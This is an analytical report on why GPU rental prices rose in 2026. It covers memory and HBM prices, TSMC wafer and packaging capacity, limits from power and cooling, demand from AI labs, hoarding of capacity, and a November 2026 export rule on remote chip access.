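Weaker sales of phones and PCs would add only a little to the supply of HBM. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% drop in shipments would free ordinary DRAM equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, but the same wafers would cover only 20–27% of that demand if converted to HBM. They forecast a smaller drop of 10–15%.

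### From memory prices to GPU rents

In early 2026 SemiAnalysis forecast that contract prices for LPDDR5 and DDR5, two common types of memory, would reach about four and five times their level a year earlier. Servers need a lot of both. Server makers worried about further increases, so they raised their prices by considerably more than their costs had risen. Operators then delayed or cancelled some clusters, which left fewer GPUs to rent.

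In the previous section's cost model, an H100 costs about $1.91 an hour to supply if every hour is rented. In January 2026 the middle of the range for one-year contracts was $1.78, a loss of $0.13 an hour, so an operator might hesitate to buy. If the server's price rose by 20%, an illustrative figure, the cost would rise to $2.19 an hour and the loss to $0.41. By March the contract rent was $2.35, above both costs, so the purchase made sense again.

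This explanation fits the summer better than the first jump in rents. SemiAnalysis reported that new Blackwell deployments had waits into June and July, so an operator who cancelled an order in January removed few GPUs from the market in February or March, when rents rose most. Demand was also rising then, and SemiAnalysis doesn't say how many clusters operators delayed. Renters may still have signed contracts early because they expected less supply later.

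Server prices kept rising, according to reports collected by Narahari (2026) in *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027*, written for the GPU marketplace Akash. Bloomberg and The Information reported in August that Nvidia had told large customers to expect increases of 15–17% on systems shipping in early 2027, because of memory. Morgan Stanley estimated the price of a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs at $7.8 million, compared with $4.0 million for the equivalent GB300 rack. Memory outside the GPUs accounted for $1.6 million of the difference, slightly more than the GPUs themselves.

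A 17% increase in hardware prices would add about $0.69 to the modelled $4.97 cost of a B200-hour. If HBM also doubled in price, as some in the industry expect for 2027, the extra $4,600 per GPU would add around $0.22 an hour, or $0.88 if Nvidia raised its price enough to keep a 75% margin. But B200 rents had already risen by $2.62 over the year to November 2026, before any of the 2027 increases applied, and higher costs can explain only part of that rise.

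### TSMC's prices and its output

TSMC has raised its prices much less than the memory makers. In July, Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, but said TSMC wouldn't suddenly charge customers four or five times as much. TSMC's gross margin rose from 62.3% in the last quarter of 2025 (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026) to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. The company attributed most of the increase to lower costs and fuller factories.

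TSMC may have raised wafer prices somewhat. In the third quarter of 2026, 3nm chips brought in 33% of its wafer revenue. If wafers were still about 85% of TSMC's $46.7 billion in sales, 3nm revenue was about $13 billion, compared with $8 billion three quarters earlier. If the price had stayed at $20,000 per wafer, TSMC would have had to increase 3nm output by more than 60% before its new factories were finished. It did convert some 5nm equipment and run its lines harder, but a higher average price probably accounts for part of the revenue increase.

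Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a rise in packaging prices that TSMC was only considering. Epoch AI puts the price of a packaging wafer for Blackwell at $17,000, so a 20% increase would add about $210 to the price of each GPU, or a cent an hour to its rent. A 10% increase in the price of a 3nm wafer would add $100–310 to each Rubin GPU.

TSMC therefore affects GPU rental prices mainly through how many wafers it makes and who gets them. Chiam and colleagues call it a kingmaker that favours AI customers over phone makers. TSMC charges less than buyers would pay, so much of the value of a scarce wafer goes to Nvidia and to whoever owns the finished GPU.

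### How long does one bottleneck last?

Packaging limited chip production from 2023 until early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American chip designers used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next. After TSMC expanded that capacity, their share fell to 83% in a single quarter. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the tightest constraint during 2025. The four companies used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced processor wafers that year, so they could get more by outbidding other customers.

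That stopped being easy in 2026, when Nvidia, Google and Amazon all moved their newest chips to 3nm. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of 3nm wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC was slow to prepare for this demand. Its yearly investment didn't pass its previous peak until 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began. Stratechery quotes Wei as saying in January 2026 that cloud companies had told TSMC its silicon was the bottleneck, and that they had planned their power supply years before.

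Sources agree that packaging was tight in 2026 but differ on whether it was easing. In March, Chiam and colleagues said it was. In July, Wei said packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He had been asked about Intel's rival packaging technology, which he welcomed because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. They may both be right, since a shortfall can shrink and still hold customers back. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that the shortfall would narrow from about 20% early in the year to 10% by the end. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of all three.

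A single bottleneck seems to last one to two years, about as long as it takes to add capacity. The overall shortage lasts longer because once one step has enough capacity, another becomes the limit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes wafers, packaging and HBM as all in short supply since 2023, which suggests that the other two were always nearly as scarce as the scarcest one. TSMC also has little reason to build packaging lines for wafers it can't make, so it expands wafer and packaging capacity together.

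The next limit may be the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on wafers, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. According to a forum post on SemiWiki, Patel's view in March 2026 was that these machines were becoming the new limit. TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans. By October it acknowledged that equipment was in tight supply, though it said it had arranged its purchases well ahead.

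### The case that supply will catch up

People who expect rents to fall can point out that forecasts of chip capacity have repeatedly been too low.

| End of year | CoWoS capacity, wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | Over 130,000 expected |
| 2027 | 200,000 or more planned |

TSMC originally planned to reach 110,000 by the end of 2026, according to 东方财富网. In May 2026, Epoch AI used a range of 90,000–110,000. The bank Mizuho raised its estimate from 120,000 to 140,000, as TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026) reported in July. Some suppliers think TSMC could reach 240,000–260,000 by the end of 2027. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 260,000 as the plan for 2028.

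Longer-term forecasts have held up better. In 2024, Epoch AI expected GPU production to grow by 30–100% a year through 2030, limited mainly by packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CoWoS packaging capacity is on course to grow by about 86% a year between the end of 2024 and the end of 2026, and HBM sales grew by 94% in 2025. Both rates are near the top of the forecast range, though neither measures GPU production directly.

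Output rose throughout the shortage. The four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. Amazon's shipments of its Trainium2 chip increased from 210,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to 335,000 in the fourth. In October, TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth from slightly above 40% to 44%. Rents rose while production was growing, so a slowdown in demand could bring them down even if every factory stayed full.

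Rival chips add less supply than their sales suggest, because Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium use the same TSMC wafers, packaging lines and HBM as Nvidia's GPUs. A wafer that goes to Amazon isn't available to Nvidia, so making rival chips instead of GPUs increases total computing only if they do more work with the scarce input. Intel's packaging and Samsung's wafers do add supply, but customers can't quickly move a finished design to them. Wei estimates that adopting a new foundry's technology and reaching volume production takes about five years.

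Taking wafers from phones is quicker but doesn't add much either. In the extreme case that Chiam and colleagues describe, it would add 0.7 million Rubins, about 7% of the 10 million GPUs that Nvidia could package in 2026.

The larger additions to supply arrive from 2027. TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and plans to spend 10–20% of it on packaging, testing and related work. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC kept the budget the same in October even though it raised its sales forecast. On average, analysts expect a budget of about $75 billion in 2027, according to 张, while Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. Since a finished wafer takes about ten weeks to become a GPU on sale, the new factories in Tainan and Arizona can't add much supply before the second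 half of 2027.

TSMC builds less than its customers ask for. Wei believes each customer is honest about its needs, but they can't all win the same business. "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth", he told analysts in July. TSMC sends its own staff to check that customers' data centres are being built. If Wei is right to discount the orders, the shortage is smaller than they imply. But in October he said that the gap between supply and demand was still large, that customers kept raising their forecasts, and that he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported.

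## Do power and cooling keep finished chips idle?

Some finished GPUs sat idle in 2026 because their owners had no powered site for them. In the clearest case, Amazon stored new Nvidia racks in warehouses while B200 rents rose. Its main shortage was electricity. Cooling has become harder with each generation of chips, but it mostly adds cost and delay.

### What has to be ready before a GPU can work

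A finished server still needs a building, electricity and cooling. The electricity comes from the grid at high voltage or from generators on the site. Transformers lower the voltage in stages. Switchgear, a set of switches and circuit breakers, distributes the current and cuts it off when something fails. Almost all of this electricity turns into heat inside the servers, and the cooling system must carry that heat outdoors.

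| What the site needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Building | Two to three years for Amazon's projects in West Texas |
| Grid connection | About three years in most of the US, up to seven for some large sites in northern Virginia |
| Large power transformer | 128 weeks |
| Transformer that links a generator to the grid | 144 weeks |
| Switchgear and chillers | Often around a year |
| Chips that control power inside the equipment | 20–52 weeks |

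The grid waits come from Fortune (2025). The transformer figures come from Vishwanath Tirupattur, a strategist at Morgan Stanley, who says the normal wait before the pandemic was 12–16 weeks. Slashdot relays a report that high-power transformers already took 24–30 months before 2020. The two figures are probably for transformers of different sizes, so the wait may not have grown as much for the largest ones. The figures for power-control chips come from Fusion Worldwide, which sells electronic parts and benefits when buyers worry about shortages.

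A developer can order all of these at once, so the site opens when the slowest one is ready. If the building takes two years, the transformers two and a half and the grid connection three, getting the transformers sooner doesn't open the site any earlier. Electrical equipment makes up less than 10% of a data centre's cost, according to Slashdot, but a single missing part can stop the project. Electricians are scarce too, and Tirupattur expects the US to be short of about 300,000 over the next ten years.

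Chips are much quicker to get once the buyer has a place in the production queue. Amazon typically buys servers a few months before a data centre opens (Bryant, 2026, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*). If the grid connection is then delayed by a year, the servers still arrive on time.

### Why air can no longer cool the racks

Each generation of Nvidia chips draws more power, and Nvidia now packs the chips closer together so that short cables can link them. Fusion Worldwide estimates that a typical rack drew about 8 kW before the AI boom. The Hopper column below assumes four eight-GPU servers in a rack, each drawing 10.2 kW.

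| | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell, 72-GPU rack | Rubin, 72-GPU rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum power of one GPU | 0.7 kW | 1.0–1.4 kW | About 1.8–2.3 kW |
| Power of a full rack | 41 kW | 120–132 kW | 180–220 kW |
| Rack power divided by number of GPUs | 1.3 kW | 1.7–1.8 kW | 2.5–3.1 kW |

The last row is higher than the first because a rack also contains CPUs, network chips and power converters.

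The amount of air a rack needs follows from a simple formula:

air flow = heat ÷ (density of air × heat capacity of air × temperature rise)

If the air warms by 15 °C as it passes through the rack, an 8 kW rack needs 0.4 cubic metres of air a second and a 132 kW rack needs 7.3. The front of a rack is about 1.3 square metres, so air would have to flow through the entire front of the 132 kW rack at 20 km/h, and faster through the gaps between components. Doubling the air speed takes roughly eight times as much fan power, so stronger fans soon become wasteful.

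Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air. With the same 15 °C rise, 2.1 litres of water a second would cool the 132 kW rack. The heat travels outdoors in four steps:

1. A cold plate, a metal block with fine channels inside, sits on each processor. Coolant, usually water with additives, flows through the channels and picks up heat.
2. Pipes in the rack collect the warm coolant. Self-sealing couplings let technicians remove a server without draining the pipes.
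3. A coolant distribution unit pumps the coolant through a heat exchanger, where the heat passes into the building's own water loop. The two liquids never mix.
4. The building's water carries the heat outside. Fans blow air over the pipes, or a cooling tower lets some of the water evaporate. In hot weather a chiller, a large refrigeration machine, may have to cool the water further.

Sites need their chillers less often when the chips can tolerate warm water. Nvidia designed its Rubin racks to accept water at 45 °C, which is hotter than the outside air almost everywhere.

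### Does cooling limit supply?

According to Newsio (2025), air cooling was enough for Amazon's earlier Nvidia chips, but Blackwell's 72-GPU racks needed liquid cooling. Amazon rejected the liquid-cooling systems on the market because they took up too much floor space or used much more water, and because suppliers couldn't provide enough of them. Its engineers instead designed a heat exchanger that fits into both existing and new data centres.

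The first Blackwell racks also overheated and leaked coolant. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Nvidia's suppliers had fixed these faults, which had delayed shipments. Conventional cooling can fail too. In November 2025, a cooling fault at a data centre near Chicago halted trading on CME's exchanges for hours.

These problems delayed racks by months but did not put a lasting limit on supply. Amazon had its own liquid cooling by mid-2025, and a year later a lack of electricity was holding up its racks. Liquid cooling also adds little to the cost. In the earlier cost model, hosting accounts for about $0.62 of the $4.97 cost of a B200-hour. If liquid cooling made hosting 20% more expensive, the total would rise by $0.12, or 2.5%.

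Cooling is a firmer limit in old buildings. A hall built for 8 kW racks may have spare electricity that Blackwell racks can't use until somebody installs pipes and pumps. SambaNova, a rival chipmaker, sells air-cooled racks for such places because new data centres take too long to build (Anthony, 2026, *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites*). Water shortages could also restrict new sites. Tirupattur cites an S&P analysis that found 43% of the world's data centres are in areas of high water stress.

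### How many GPUs can one gigawatt run?

Cooling matters most for the electricity it uses, since every kilowatt that goes to chillers and fans is unavailable to the chips. NVIDIA's *What are operators using to identify and close the gap* (2026) describes the resulting difference between the power an operator has contracted and the number of GPUs it can run. The calculation is

number of GPUs = power of the site ÷ (rack power per GPU × overhead)

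The cost model uses an overhead of 1.1, meaning that cooling and losses add 10% to what the servers draw. One gigawatt can then run:

- about 710,000 H100s
- 500,000–550,000 Blackwell GPUs
- 300,000–360,000 Rubin GPUs

The SemiAnalysis figures for large contracts mentioned earlier imply a similar number, about 480,000 Blackwell GPUs per gigawatt. At a site with inefficient cooling and an overhead of 1.4, the number drops to about 390,000.

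Nvidia could package about 10.2 million Blackwell-sized GPUs in 2026, which would need about 21 GW. Slashdot reports an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that about 12 GW of data centres should open in the US during the year, of which only a third was under active construction. Morgan Stanley expects the US to have 55% of the world's AI computing. If the US has the same share of new data centres, the world would add about 22 GW, close to what the GPUs would need.

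By this estimate, the new buildings have just enough room for Nvidia's chips and almost none left for Google's and Amazon's, and some of that room will go to ordinary computing. If a few large projects are late, there won't be room to install all the finished chips. The estimate is crude, because companies also retire old servers and many GPUs packaged late in 2026 won't need a site until 2027.

### Access to power matters more than its price

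In the cost model, electricity makes up 8% of the cost of an H100-hour. For a B200-hour, it makes up about $0.32 of $4.97, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost by about 6%.

A company that already owns a B200 but can't switch it on would pay far more than double the model's electricity price to run it. In late November 2026, the chip would have rented for $7.21 an hour in Silicon Data's index. Hosting and upkeep take $1.10 of that, and the chip and its share of the server and cooling use 2.1 kilowatt-hours each hour. The owner would break even at an electricity price of about $2.90 per kilowatt-hour, or 19 times the price in the model.

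The same reasoning applies to whole sites. A gigawatt of Blackwell GPUs rented 70% of the time at $7.21 per GPU-hour brings in about $1.8 billion a month. Doubling the price of its electricity adds about $110 million a month in costs. If generator power at twice the grid price lets a developer open one month earlier, that month's rent could cover the extra cost for well over a year. Long contracts bring in less than $7.21 per GPU-hour, but even at half that rate, the month's rent would cover about eight months of the extra cost.

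### Which prices rise when chips are short, and which when sites are short?

The number of GPUs available to rent is the number of chips that exist or the number of places with power to run them, whichever is smaller. Rental prices depend only on that smaller number. Prices earlier in the supply chain also depend on which of the two is smaller.

In the hypothetical market from the first section, 900 GPUs rented for $3 an hour because customers willing to pay at least that much wanted 1,000. Suppose there are 900 chips and data centres have room for 1,200. Data centres compete for tenants, so hosting is cheap. Cloud companies compete for chips, so chip prices rise along with rents, and Nvidia can raise its price until it has taken most of the difference between the $3 rent and the cloud companies' other costs.

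Now suppose there are 1,200 chips but data centres have room for only 900. The rent is still $3 because the other 300 chips are in storage. An extra chip adds no income until there is room for it, so buyers stop ordering, sellers of spare chips have to cut their prices, and chip owners compete for space by offering data centres more. If Nvidia halved its price, the rent would not change. If a developer opened a site for 200 more chips, 1,100 would be running and the rent would fall to $2.

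| | Chips are short | Powered sites are short |
|---|---|---|
| Rent of working GPUs | High | High |
| Price of new chips | Rises with rents | Can fall |
| Price of hosting | Close to cost | Rises with rents |
| What stands idle | Empty halls | Chips in warehouses |
| What lowers rents | More chips | More powered sites |

A fall in chip prices therefore doesn't always mean that rents will fall. Forecasts that treat rent as a fixed multiple of the chip's price, as the Moore's law account does, would be wrong in the right-hand column for as long as sites are in short supply.

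A shortage of sites also favours chips that do more work per kilowatt. 李 reports in *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险”* that Morgan Stanley expects the shortage to hurt Google's TPUs and similar custom chips before it hurts Nvidia, because it thinks Nvidia's GPUs produce more tokens per gigawatt.

The effect on old chips is less obvious. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm that Bryant cites, suggests removing them from existing data centres to make room for new ones. At Silicon Data's November rents, a kilowatt of rack power earned $2.42 an hour running H100s and $3.93 running B200s. Replacing the H100s would therefore bring in about $1.50 more an hour, but payments on the new hardware would be about $1.90, so the owner would lose money unless the H100s resold for a very good price. An owner with B200s already in storage has to make those payments anyway, and would gain from the swap. Most H100s are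 therefore safe from replacement while data centre sites are scarce, but those owned by companies with many new chips in storage may not be.

### Which chips waited for power in 2026?

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that he might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and that this was his current problem, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Is Sitting on a Pile of Unused GPUs* (2025). In February 2026 Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, named power, land and supply chains as constraints, in a statement that Tunguz collected.

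The best evidence comes from internal Amazon emails obtained by Business Insider and summarised in *Amazon’s $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026). Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of GB300 racks in August 2026 and another $3 billion every month "for the foreseeable future". Some of its data centres had room for more racks but not enough electricity to turn them on. At least one team had no clear plan for getting the racks into data centres.

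Morgan Stanley estimates that a rack costs $4.0 million. At that price, the August delivery would be about 1,250 racks with 90,000 GPUs, which need roughly 180 MW. Each later month would add 54,000 GPUs and 110 MW. Amazon already runs 13.9 GW of data centres and has another 44 GW in development, according to a count reported by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. Each later delivery therefore needs less than 1% of Amazon's current capacity, so the stock in the warehouses is worth a lot of money but may still be small compared with Amazon's fleet. The emails list deliveries but not how many racks left the warehouses each month.

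Amazon says some of the storage is deliberate. A spokesperson called keeping finished racks in a warehouse "best business practice", according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). Amazon used to take ownership of racks only when they reached a data centre, but it now does so earlier in the supply chain to secure hardware. It probably wouldn't have made this change if it could buy chips whenever it liked. But Amazon's executives don't deny that sites are short. 华尔街见闻 reports that the head of Amazon's AI infrastructure promised in 2023 that capacity would stop being tight by 2027, and that Amazon now expects demand to exceed capacity in that year too.

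These chips also differ from the unsold ones in the example because Nvidia has already been paid for them. Nvidia had not cut its list prices by autumn 2026, and it told large customers to expect higher ones. GB300s in a warehouse are still worth something to an owner who expects power in three months, but an owner who expects to wait two years would do better to buy Rubins later. If many buyers reached that conclusion, prices would start to fall.

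Nvidia has committed up to $118 billion to support customers' data centres, according to InternetUA. This may be another way to give customers money back. When sites are scarcer than chips, helping to pay for sites sells more chips than a discount would. Nvidia warns in a filing that shortages of land, power, buildings or capital could hurt its results, according to 华尔街见闻.

Rental prices are consistent with either kind of shortage. Silicon Data's index for B200s at neoclouds was $6.01 in mid-October, 40% above its January low, while Amazon's racks were in storage. Rich Privorotsky, a trader at Goldman Sachs, wrote that month that even old A100s were holding their value because working computing capacity was so scarce. In the three months to early December, the B200's rental price rose from $6.38 to $8.92 on Ornn's index and from $5.52 to $6.62 on SemiAnalysis's. In the meantime, though, The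 Information had reported unsold servers, which could mean a lack of sites or customers.

Other companies were short of chips rather than sites. Fortune (2026) reported that even Nvidia's researchers couldn't get enough GPUs in April 2026, and OpenAI's president called dividing them up "pain and suffering". By autumn the balance had shifted. SemiAnalysis considered GPUs easier to get than power, according to 华尔街见闻's *SemiAnalysis：现在GPU过剩，2028年数据中心就过剩了*. Bryant quotes a report by Morgan Stanley's analysts saying that "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them". Most likely, sites became the tighter limit for the largest American buyers during 2026, while chips stayed scarce enough for Nvidia to keep its margin.

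### Can gas, flexible power and sites abroad close the gap?

Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be 32 GW short of electricity over 2026–2028, about 34% of what they need. The missing power could run roughly 16 million Blackwell GPUs or 10–12 million Rubins. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026) explains that the bank has already counted electricity from gas turbines, fuel cells and other workarounds as supply.

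The bank's central forecast is that by 2028 developers will have installed 19 GW of on-site gas turbines and engines and about 6 GW of Bloom Energy fuel cells. Those workarounds would close 44% of a gap that would otherwise be about 57 GW, but much of the equipment isn't running yet. Turbine makers are also behind on production, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimates that the existing American workforce can install only 10–20 GW of gas generation a year for all uses. A permit dispute over a gas pipeline has already delayed Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico.

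Smoothing out power use could make room for more GPUs on existing grid connections. AI training makes thousands of chips start and stop together, so operators size a site for its peak power use. Nvidia's GB300 racks store a little energy to smooth out the peaks, and Futurum Group's *Is NVIDIA’s GB300 NVL72 Power Shelf the Answer to AI’s Grid Strain?* explains that this lets operators size sites closer to average use. If average use is 85% of the peak, an illustrative figure, the same connection could run up to 18% more GPUs.

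A site can also connect to the grid sooner by agreeing to switch off when the grid is strained. Switching off for 1% of the year, or 88 hours, loses about 1% of the year's rent, while waiting an extra year for a connection without that condition loses a full year's rent. Such an agreement looks worthwhile for any developer whose utility offers one, but figures for how many gigawatts these agreements have added are hard to find.

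Sites abroad offer only limited relief. Morgan Stanley still expects the United States to have 55% of the world's AI computing, down from its earlier forecast of 60%, because Europe is slow to issue permits and the Middle East carries political risk.

Some American projects are behind schedule. The 1.3 GW site in Wisconsin that Oracle calls Project Lighthouse may not get full power until October 2028 or even spring 2029, after regulators reopened the approval of its transmission line. According to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026), Morgan Stanley expects about 5 GW of American capacity to open in 2029, a year late. The governor of Texas ordered an audit of every data-centre project seeking a grid connection. BloombergNEF puts the affected projects at 49.8 GW, about a fifth of the American total, Data Center World reports.

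Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis disagree with the pessimists and forecast, in *Datacenters 2027*, that the world will add more than 50 GW of data centres in 2027. The investor Brad Gerstner expects only about 25 GW. SemiAnalysis counts over 24 GW at just 40 campuses in an advanced stage of construction. Most of these campuses are more than half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment already in place outside. SemiAnalysis says its forecast allows for late deliveries and labour shortages.

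A count of half-finished buildings is better evidence than a count of announcements, because many announced projects are never built. Bryant reports that half of the large projects announced for 2026 had not broken ground, but those projects would not have housed chips this year or next anyway. However, SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its forecast, and a building with its equipment installed can still have to wait for a grid connection, as Oracle's in Wisconsin may.

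Whether new sites provide 25 or 50 GW will determine whether the market is short of power or chips. Memory makers' customers wanted enough HBM in 2026 for about 15 million GPUs with as much memory as a Rubin. If all of it went into Rubins, they would need 41–50 GW. With 50 GW of new sites, nearly every chip could be installed, and chip supply would again be the limit. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues suggest that memory and processors could become the main constraint in 2027–2028. With 25 GW, up to half of the chips would have to wait for power, Nvidia would struggle to keep its prices up, and owners of working GPUs could keep charging high rents.

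## Does demand explain the rise, and could a glut reverse it?

Growing demand explains most of the 2026 rise in GPU rental prices. Supply also grew quickly, but demand grew somewhat faster, and a small gap between the two can change prices a lot. Supply can also outgrow demand and push prices down. In November 2026 some rental prices dropped sharply, and people in the market disagreed about whether a glut had begun.

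### Why a small shortage has a large effect

The number of GPUs available to rent is nearly fixed for months at a time, so when customers want more than are available, rental prices rise until demand falls to match supply.

How far it rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which customers cut their use when the price goes up by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.5, a rent increase of 10% reduces use by about 5%. When the elasticity stays the same at every price,

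new rent ÷ old rent = (growth in demand ÷ growth in supply)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

Growth in demand means the increase in GPU-hours customers would want if the rent had not changed. Suppose GPUs rent for $2 an hour, the price elasticity of demand is 0.5 and demand grows by 10%. With no new supply, the rent rises by a factor of 1.1^(1/0.5) = 1.1², or 21%, to $2.42.

The 0.5 is illustrative, because good measurements of this elasticity are hard to find. SemiAnalysis called demand "relatively inelastic (for now)" in spring 2026, on the grounds that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost. A task might cost a customer $1, half of it for GPU rent, and be worth $5. If the rent doubles, the task costs $1.50, still well below its value. The rent could rise to nine times its original level before the customer lost money. But customers with less valuable uses determine the rent, and they would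 stop buying much earlier.

GPU supply and demand are both growing very fast, and rents depend on the difference between their growth rates. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025 and expected similar growth in 2026. The table shows what happens to rents when supply triples in a year.

| Growth in demand | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
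| 2.5-fold | −46% | −31% | −17% |
| 3-fold | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3.5-fold | +67% | +36% | +17% |
| 4-fold | +161% | +78% | +33% |

Silicon Data's index rose 57% over the year to late November 2026. With an elasticity of 0.5, demand would have had to grow about 3.8-fold to produce that rise. If demand had grown 2.5-fold instead, rents would have fallen by almost a third. A glut could therefore occur even while customers' computing needs are growing, if supply grows faster.

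### What customers wanted in 2026

The best-documented new demand came from coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct software over many steps. One request to an agent can set off hundreds of calls to a model, so someone using an agent needs far more computing than someone using a chatbot. SemiAnalysis reported that its staff used billions of tokens in a week, at about $5 per million. It forecast that by the end of 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would write more than 20% of the code changes developers save each day. Image and video generators added to the demand early in the year.

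Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion three months later, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By May it was approaching $45 billion. Anthropic's spending on computing reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as the year before.

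At $3 an hour, Anthropic's extra $3 billion a quarter, added in three months, would rent about 460,000 H100s around the clock. That is roughly 3% of the AI computing power in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause of the tight supply.

Customers also seem to have wanted more computing than they could get, which rising revenue alone would not show. *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) linked outages at Anthropic and cancelled products at OpenAI to a lack of computing. SemiAnalysis reported that some H100 customers renewed for four more years at the rents they had agreed two or three years earlier. They would hardly have done that for an old chip if they had expected to find something cheaper soon.

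The timing also supports demand as the explanation. Anthropic's revenue roughly tripled in the first quarter of 2026, when most of the jump in H100 contract rents happened. High memory prices probably mattered less, because most of the clusters that operators delayed were due to open later in the year.

### Who uses the rest of the world's computing?

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15%, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. It calls these estimates tentative, especially for Google and Meta, which divide their chips among many uses.

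The other half is also in use. Google and Meta use a lot of it to choose which posts and ads people see, and Google rents some of it to other companies. Smaller AI developers, companies that run open-weight models, and researchers in fields such as biology and robotics use much of the rest.

The big developers can still grow by outbidding other users for rented GPUs. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20% of the world's computing and quadruple their computing each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Meanwhile, users with modest budgets compete for GPUs against companies whose revenue is growing several-fold a year. Once the two companies have most of the world's computing, they can grow only as fast as total supply.

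Epoch AI's figures include some capacity that was not yet in use. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but if installation takes three to six months, only 12–16 million were running. The other 20–40% was still in transit, in storage or being installed.

### Contracts, hoarding and hidden spare capacity

Most GPUs are under contract, so a small change in demand can have a large effect on the rent for the few that are not. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 GPUs, customers hold 900 on long contracts and 100 are available to rent. New customers want 20 GPUs, which is 2% of the fleet but 20% of those available. Again with an elasticity of 0.5, the rent would rise by 4% if all 1,000 came up for rent every month, but it rises by 44% with only 100 available.

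Customers make this worse when they keep GPUs they don't currently need. Many held on to their on-demand machines in early 2026. According to SemiAnalysis, large AI developers kept older chips off the market by renewing their H100 and H200 contracts while they waited for bigger Blackwell clusters.

Keeping idle GPUs can be sensible for each customer. Suppose a developer renting 64 H100s at $2.60 an hour each has no work for them for a month. Returning them saves about $121,000. But if the developer then has to pay $1 more per GPU-hour for the next year, the extra cost is about $561,000. Keeping them is the better choice if the chance of that price increase is more than about 22%, even ignoring the risk of finding no machines at all.

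Providers also buy early. SemiAnalysis describes neoclouds that ordered more hardware because they expected prices to rise, which tightened supply and pushed prices up further. These orders make demand look stronger now and weaker later, when the buyers already have what they need.

Outsiders can't easily see how much computing capacity customers are hoarding, because a GPU that a customer pays for but doesn't use still counts as rented, and occupancy stays at 100%. If the contract holders in the example left 5% of their GPUs idle and then offered them to others, 145 GPUs would be available to customers who want 120 at the original rent. The rent would fall to almost a third below its original level, even with no new chips and no drop in the work customers do.

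Hoarding also tends to end suddenly. While rents are rising, keeping an idle GPU insures a customer against having to rent one later at a higher price. Once customers expect rents to fall, they no longer need that insurance, and everyone holding idle GPUs has a reason to return or sublet them at the same time.

### The November 2026 episode

On 16 November the US Commerce Department filed a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips over the internet. Export controls already prevented them from buying the best chips, but they could rent the same ones in countries such as Malaysia. BIS (2026), the bureau that administers the controls, said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes, as background,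 the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China while also renting out computing to Chinese customers.

The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main parts:

- Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China, or in other countries under American arms embargoes, needs a licence.
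- Computing is significant above a total processing performance of 12 million. Like Epoch AI's measure of performance, it multiplies speed by the number of bits, so the threshold works out at about 760 H100s or 330 B200s.
- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
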